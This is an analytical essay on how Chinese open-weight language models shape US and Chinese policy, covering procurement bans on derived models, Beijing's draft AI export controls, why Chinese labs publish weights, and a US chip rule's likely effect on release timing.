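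Anthropic made its models harder to distil. It reported in October that it had banned tens of thousands of accounts and cut by 90 to 99% the amount of reasoning text outsiders could extract from Claude. David Sacks suggested that such defences could reduce the need for government intervention.

Congress has focused on what the government itself buys. The Senate's version of the next defence law would bar the Pentagon from using models from ten Chinese developers, including Alibaba, Moonshot, Zhipu and DeepSeek. It would also bar models substantially derived from theirs by further training, merging or distillation. In the House, the China FIREWALL Act would extend a ban to all federal agencies and to software that relies on such models. A third bill would promote American open models and publicise the risks of Chinese ones, according to The Star's *Congress advances new bill to give US edge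 in open-source AI race* (2026).

The provision on derived models is some of the best evidence that open weights, and not just Chinese companies, have affected American policy, because a company cannot download a closed model, retrain it and sell it under a new name. Under the Senate's wording, the Pentagon probably could not buy Harvey's legal model, which is built on Kimi K3, or the financial model that CTGT distilled from DeepSeek's. But the provision was still a proposal in the autumn, and it would not stop either company from selling to private customers.

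On November 20 the Republican chairmen of two House committees asked for further restrictions, under which federal contractors would stop using Chinese models in their government work and operators of critical infrastructure would keep such models away from high-risk tasks. They also proposed that products come with an "AI bill of materials" listing the models inside them. IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026) describes what they learned from three American companies. Airbnb uses customised Qwen models for about 80,000 exchanges a day with guests and hosts, and to summarise roughly 250,000 support cases and calls. The public learned that Cursor had built Composer 2 on a Moonshot model only when an independent developer noticed.

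The chairmen fear a repeat of the $5 billion programme to remove Huawei and ZTE equipment. DoorDash's answers support that fear only in part. The company has deployed 25 Chinese model families and expects it would need six months to replace one that is embedded in a larger system. It could stop most of its other uses of Chinese models almost immediately. A six-month replacement would seriously inconvenience a company, but replacing Huawei's equipment has taken years.

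### Xi's speech and the October export controls

Chinese leaders have publicly endorsed open models. In July 2026 Xi Jinping attended the World Artificial Intelligence Conference in Shanghai in person for the first time and called on the world to "encourage open-source development and openness, cooperation and sharing" (quoted in *U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem*). He also announced a 29-country World AI Cooperation Organisation, based in Shanghai, and 5,000 training places for people from developing countries, far fewer than Huawei has promised in Pakistan alone.

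China approved the full text of its "AI+" plan on July 31, 2025, and Interconnects found that it treats open models much as the White House plan of the same month does. The House committees report that China's cabinet, the State Council, had called for an open-source AI ecosystem with "international influence". The committees also quote researchers at a state academy who recommended combining "low-cost technology exports" with "high-stickiness ecosystem binding". This advice shows that some people in state institutions want the dependence that Sharma warns about, although the researchers were not setting policy.

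Beijing also wants more control over what leaves the country. In July the Financial Times reported that the commerce ministry was asking Alibaba, ByteDance and Zhipu whether foreigners should still be able to download their weights freely. On October 16 the ministry proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies. According to Law360's *China Tightens Export Controls On AI, Biotech Technologies*, the announcement covers 40 items in all, including biotechnology and solar power.

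Beijing's draft AI export controls would exempt technology already made public through open-source releases or papers, and would simplify licensing for open-source exports, according to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (October 2026). The draft would restrict companies' deployment of certain models overseas but would still let them serve foreign users through websites, apps or APIs.

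The exemption gives up little control, because Beijing cannot recall weights that are already public. But the developer of a new restricted model might need a licence, even a simplified one, before releasing its weights. That would give officials a say over each new version, which is the leverage Cheung and Wang expected Beijing to seek. The ministry says one of its aims is to prevent misuse, and GLM-5.3's hacking ability gives it a reason to do so. Either way, Chinese officials appear to consider the strongest open models too important to leave entirely to the companies.

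### Why Chinese companies publish their weights

The House committees call open release a "deliberate PRC strategy". If they are right, the releases should continue for as long as they serve Beijing, but if Chinese companies publish models for their own reasons, the releases could stop when those reasons no longer apply.

Kotasthane and colleagues, at the Indian think tank Takshashila, offer five explanations for why Chinese labs release open models, which could all be true. Chinese labs train models cheaply, so they give away less than it seems. Open models earn China prestige. They undercut the prices American labs depend on. The Chinese financial system channels household savings into cheap loans and investment, so companies can afford losses. Free models also create demand for other things China sells, such as cloud computing and energy equipment.

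The first explanation is weak by itself, because a company that gives away an expensive model must expect a return or have someone else to pay for it. DeepSeek put the cost of training R1 at $294,000, but that covered only the last stage, and the base model had already cost millions. Kotasthane and colleagues cite an estimate of about $200 million for a leading open-weight model in 2026.

Alibaba has a clear return from publishing open models. Its chairman, Joe Tsai, says they increase demand for computing, which Alibaba rents out, and its cloud revenue rose 34% in the year to September 2025. Moonshot has no large cloud business. Its founder, Yang Zhilin, said in March 2024 that publishing would probably be irrational if he had a leading model, and that laggards might do it "to stir things up". But by August 2025 he had published Kimi K2. He said openness brings in customers who build on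 the base model, though it does not improve the model itself. His example was a startup making a legal agent, which is almost exactly what Harvey later did with K3.

The state can help provide cheap capital without planning to gain influence. By early 2026, companies had registered 820 language models with China's internet regulator. Kotasthane and colleagues compare this with solar panels, where easy money and encouragement from officials led to far more production than China could use. In such a crowded market, a company may publish its model simply because nobody will pay for it. USCC disagrees, calling open release "a coherent doctrine". It says open models also spread through Chinese factories and logistics, where their use produces data that improves later models.

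Other writers attribute open release to American export controls, and some say Chinese labs publish their models because they lack the chips to serve customers themselves. Kotasthane and colleagues reject this explanation because Alibaba, which has the most computing power in China, also publishes the most models, and Meta published Llama without facing any export controls. These examples show only that a chip shortage is not the sole cause. Alibaba may publish to sell cloud services, and Moonshot partly because it cannot serve everyone. Moonshot stopped taking subscriptions three days after unveiling K3.

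*U.S. Technological Containment* argues more broadly that American controls make everyone in China value software they can run and change without foreign permission. Its evidence comes from GitHub, where developers copy, or "fork", one another's projects to work on them. Around major American policy announcements, weekly forks of language-model projects rose by 0.143 per project among Chinese developers and by 0.012 among Americans. The difference was largest after controls on chips.

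This association may have another cause. OpenAI and Anthropic do not offer their services in China, so each advance in AI gives Chinese developers more reason to look for open models, regardless of US chip controls. The first broad controls came in October 2022, less than two months before ChatGPT. Forks also measure what programmers do with published code, so they do not show why Alibaba or Moonshot decided to publish.

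Lambert thinks the companies probably chose openness themselves, to catch up and win users quickly, when AI was still a minor issue for Beijing. In his account, officials then adopted a strategy that was already working. The order of events supports him. Kotasthane and colleagues find no evidence that the government contributed to DeepSeek's breakthrough, and think the praise it received abroad persuaded officials to keep models open. China's five-year plan had promoted open-source software since 2021, but that is a much weaker step than asking companies to give away their best models.

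The most useful evidence comes from cases where a company and the government want different things. Moonshot, Alibaba and MiniMax have all made some licences more restrictive as their models became more valuable. If the government wanted the models used as widely as possible abroad, it had reason to stop them, but there is no public sign that it tried. Subsidies are less informative. Some provinces pay 20 to 50% of the cloud costs of training a model, but the discount is for training, not for publishing. A company that kept publishing at a loss on official orders, or one that wanted to publish and had to stop, would be better evidence of state strategy. The October controls could produce the second kind of case.

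Kotasthane and colleagues expect Beijing to restrict releases gradually, starting in late 2028. They think that by then a few large companies will dominate, foreign customers will find it hard to leave Chinese clouds, and other countries' open models will keep American prices down without China's help. China's leverage would depend on how long others need to replace what it withholds. Kotasthane and colleagues consider 12 to 18 months a useful period of leverage. Amazon's Ergo trails Kimi K3.1 Pro by about three months, so China would gain little by withholding its models now, and would lose users.

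### Chips and the rule on overseas data centres

Chip controls have little effect on models that are already public. A government that holds the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro can run them for as long as its hardware lasts. At four bits per parameter, the model's 2.8 trillion parameters fill 1.4 terabytes, more than 17 of Nvidia's H100 chips can hold. The controls can hinder new models more, because developers need far more chips to train a model, and to run the experiments beforehand, than to run the finished one.

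Chinese labs got around the controls by renting Nvidia chips located outside China. A rule that took effect on November 19, 2026 was meant to stop this. It requires a licence for advanced chips in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (November 2026). Five days later the Commerce Department announced that it had listed the Alibaba subsidiary, along with six companies linked to Megaspeed, a Singaporean firm suspected of routing Nvidia chips to China.

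Moonshot expects the time between its major releases to grow from the usual six months to 12 months or more if it loses all its overseas computing, according to unnamed sources in The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026). The estimate is fairly credible because Moonshot is preparing to sell shares and has little reason to exaggerate its difficulties. But Moonshot may not lose everything, since some data centres may get licences or evade the rule, and Chinese chips could replace part of the loss. However, American labs are also making distillation harder, and The Information's *Chinese AI Firms Confront Dire Future as U.S. Tightens Access to Chips* discusses the two problems together.

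Slower releases could widen the gap between open models and the closed frontier. Kimi K3.1 Pro was about two months behind the frontier on the day Moonshot published its weights, and such a lag grows until the next release. If Moonshot were the only source of leading open models and always released them two months behind, the lag would average five months and peak at eight with a six-month release cycle. With a 12-month cycle, it would average eight months and peak at 14. A lab with less computing power would probably also be further behind at each release.

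DeepSeek, Alibaba and Z.ai will also publish models between Moonshot's releases, though they face the same rule, which does not apply to Amazon. If Chinese labs slow down and Amazon keeps publishing, the best open-weight model could soon be American, and countries that build on open models would have less reason to choose a Chinese one.

The rule gives the narrow view some support. If American officials can halve a leading Chinese lab's pace by controlling chips, then that lab's influence abroad depends on hardware that another government controls, and whoever controls computing has more power than whoever publishes weights. The rule is also poor evidence that the US government fears openness itself, because it would slow a Chinese lab with closed models just as much.

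The chip rule bears on whether open-weight models shape geopolitics because it affects countries that use Chinese models. A ministry that adopted Qwen or Kimi to avoid depending on the United States may find that the timing of the next version depends on an American chip rule. It would keep its current model but be less independent than it had hoped.

Moonshot released Kimi K3 in July 2026. At its usual pace, its next major model would come around January 2027, and at the slower pace, in July 2027 or later. Moonshot may have done most of the training for that model before November, so a January release would not prove that the rule had failed, and the timing of the following model will be a better test.
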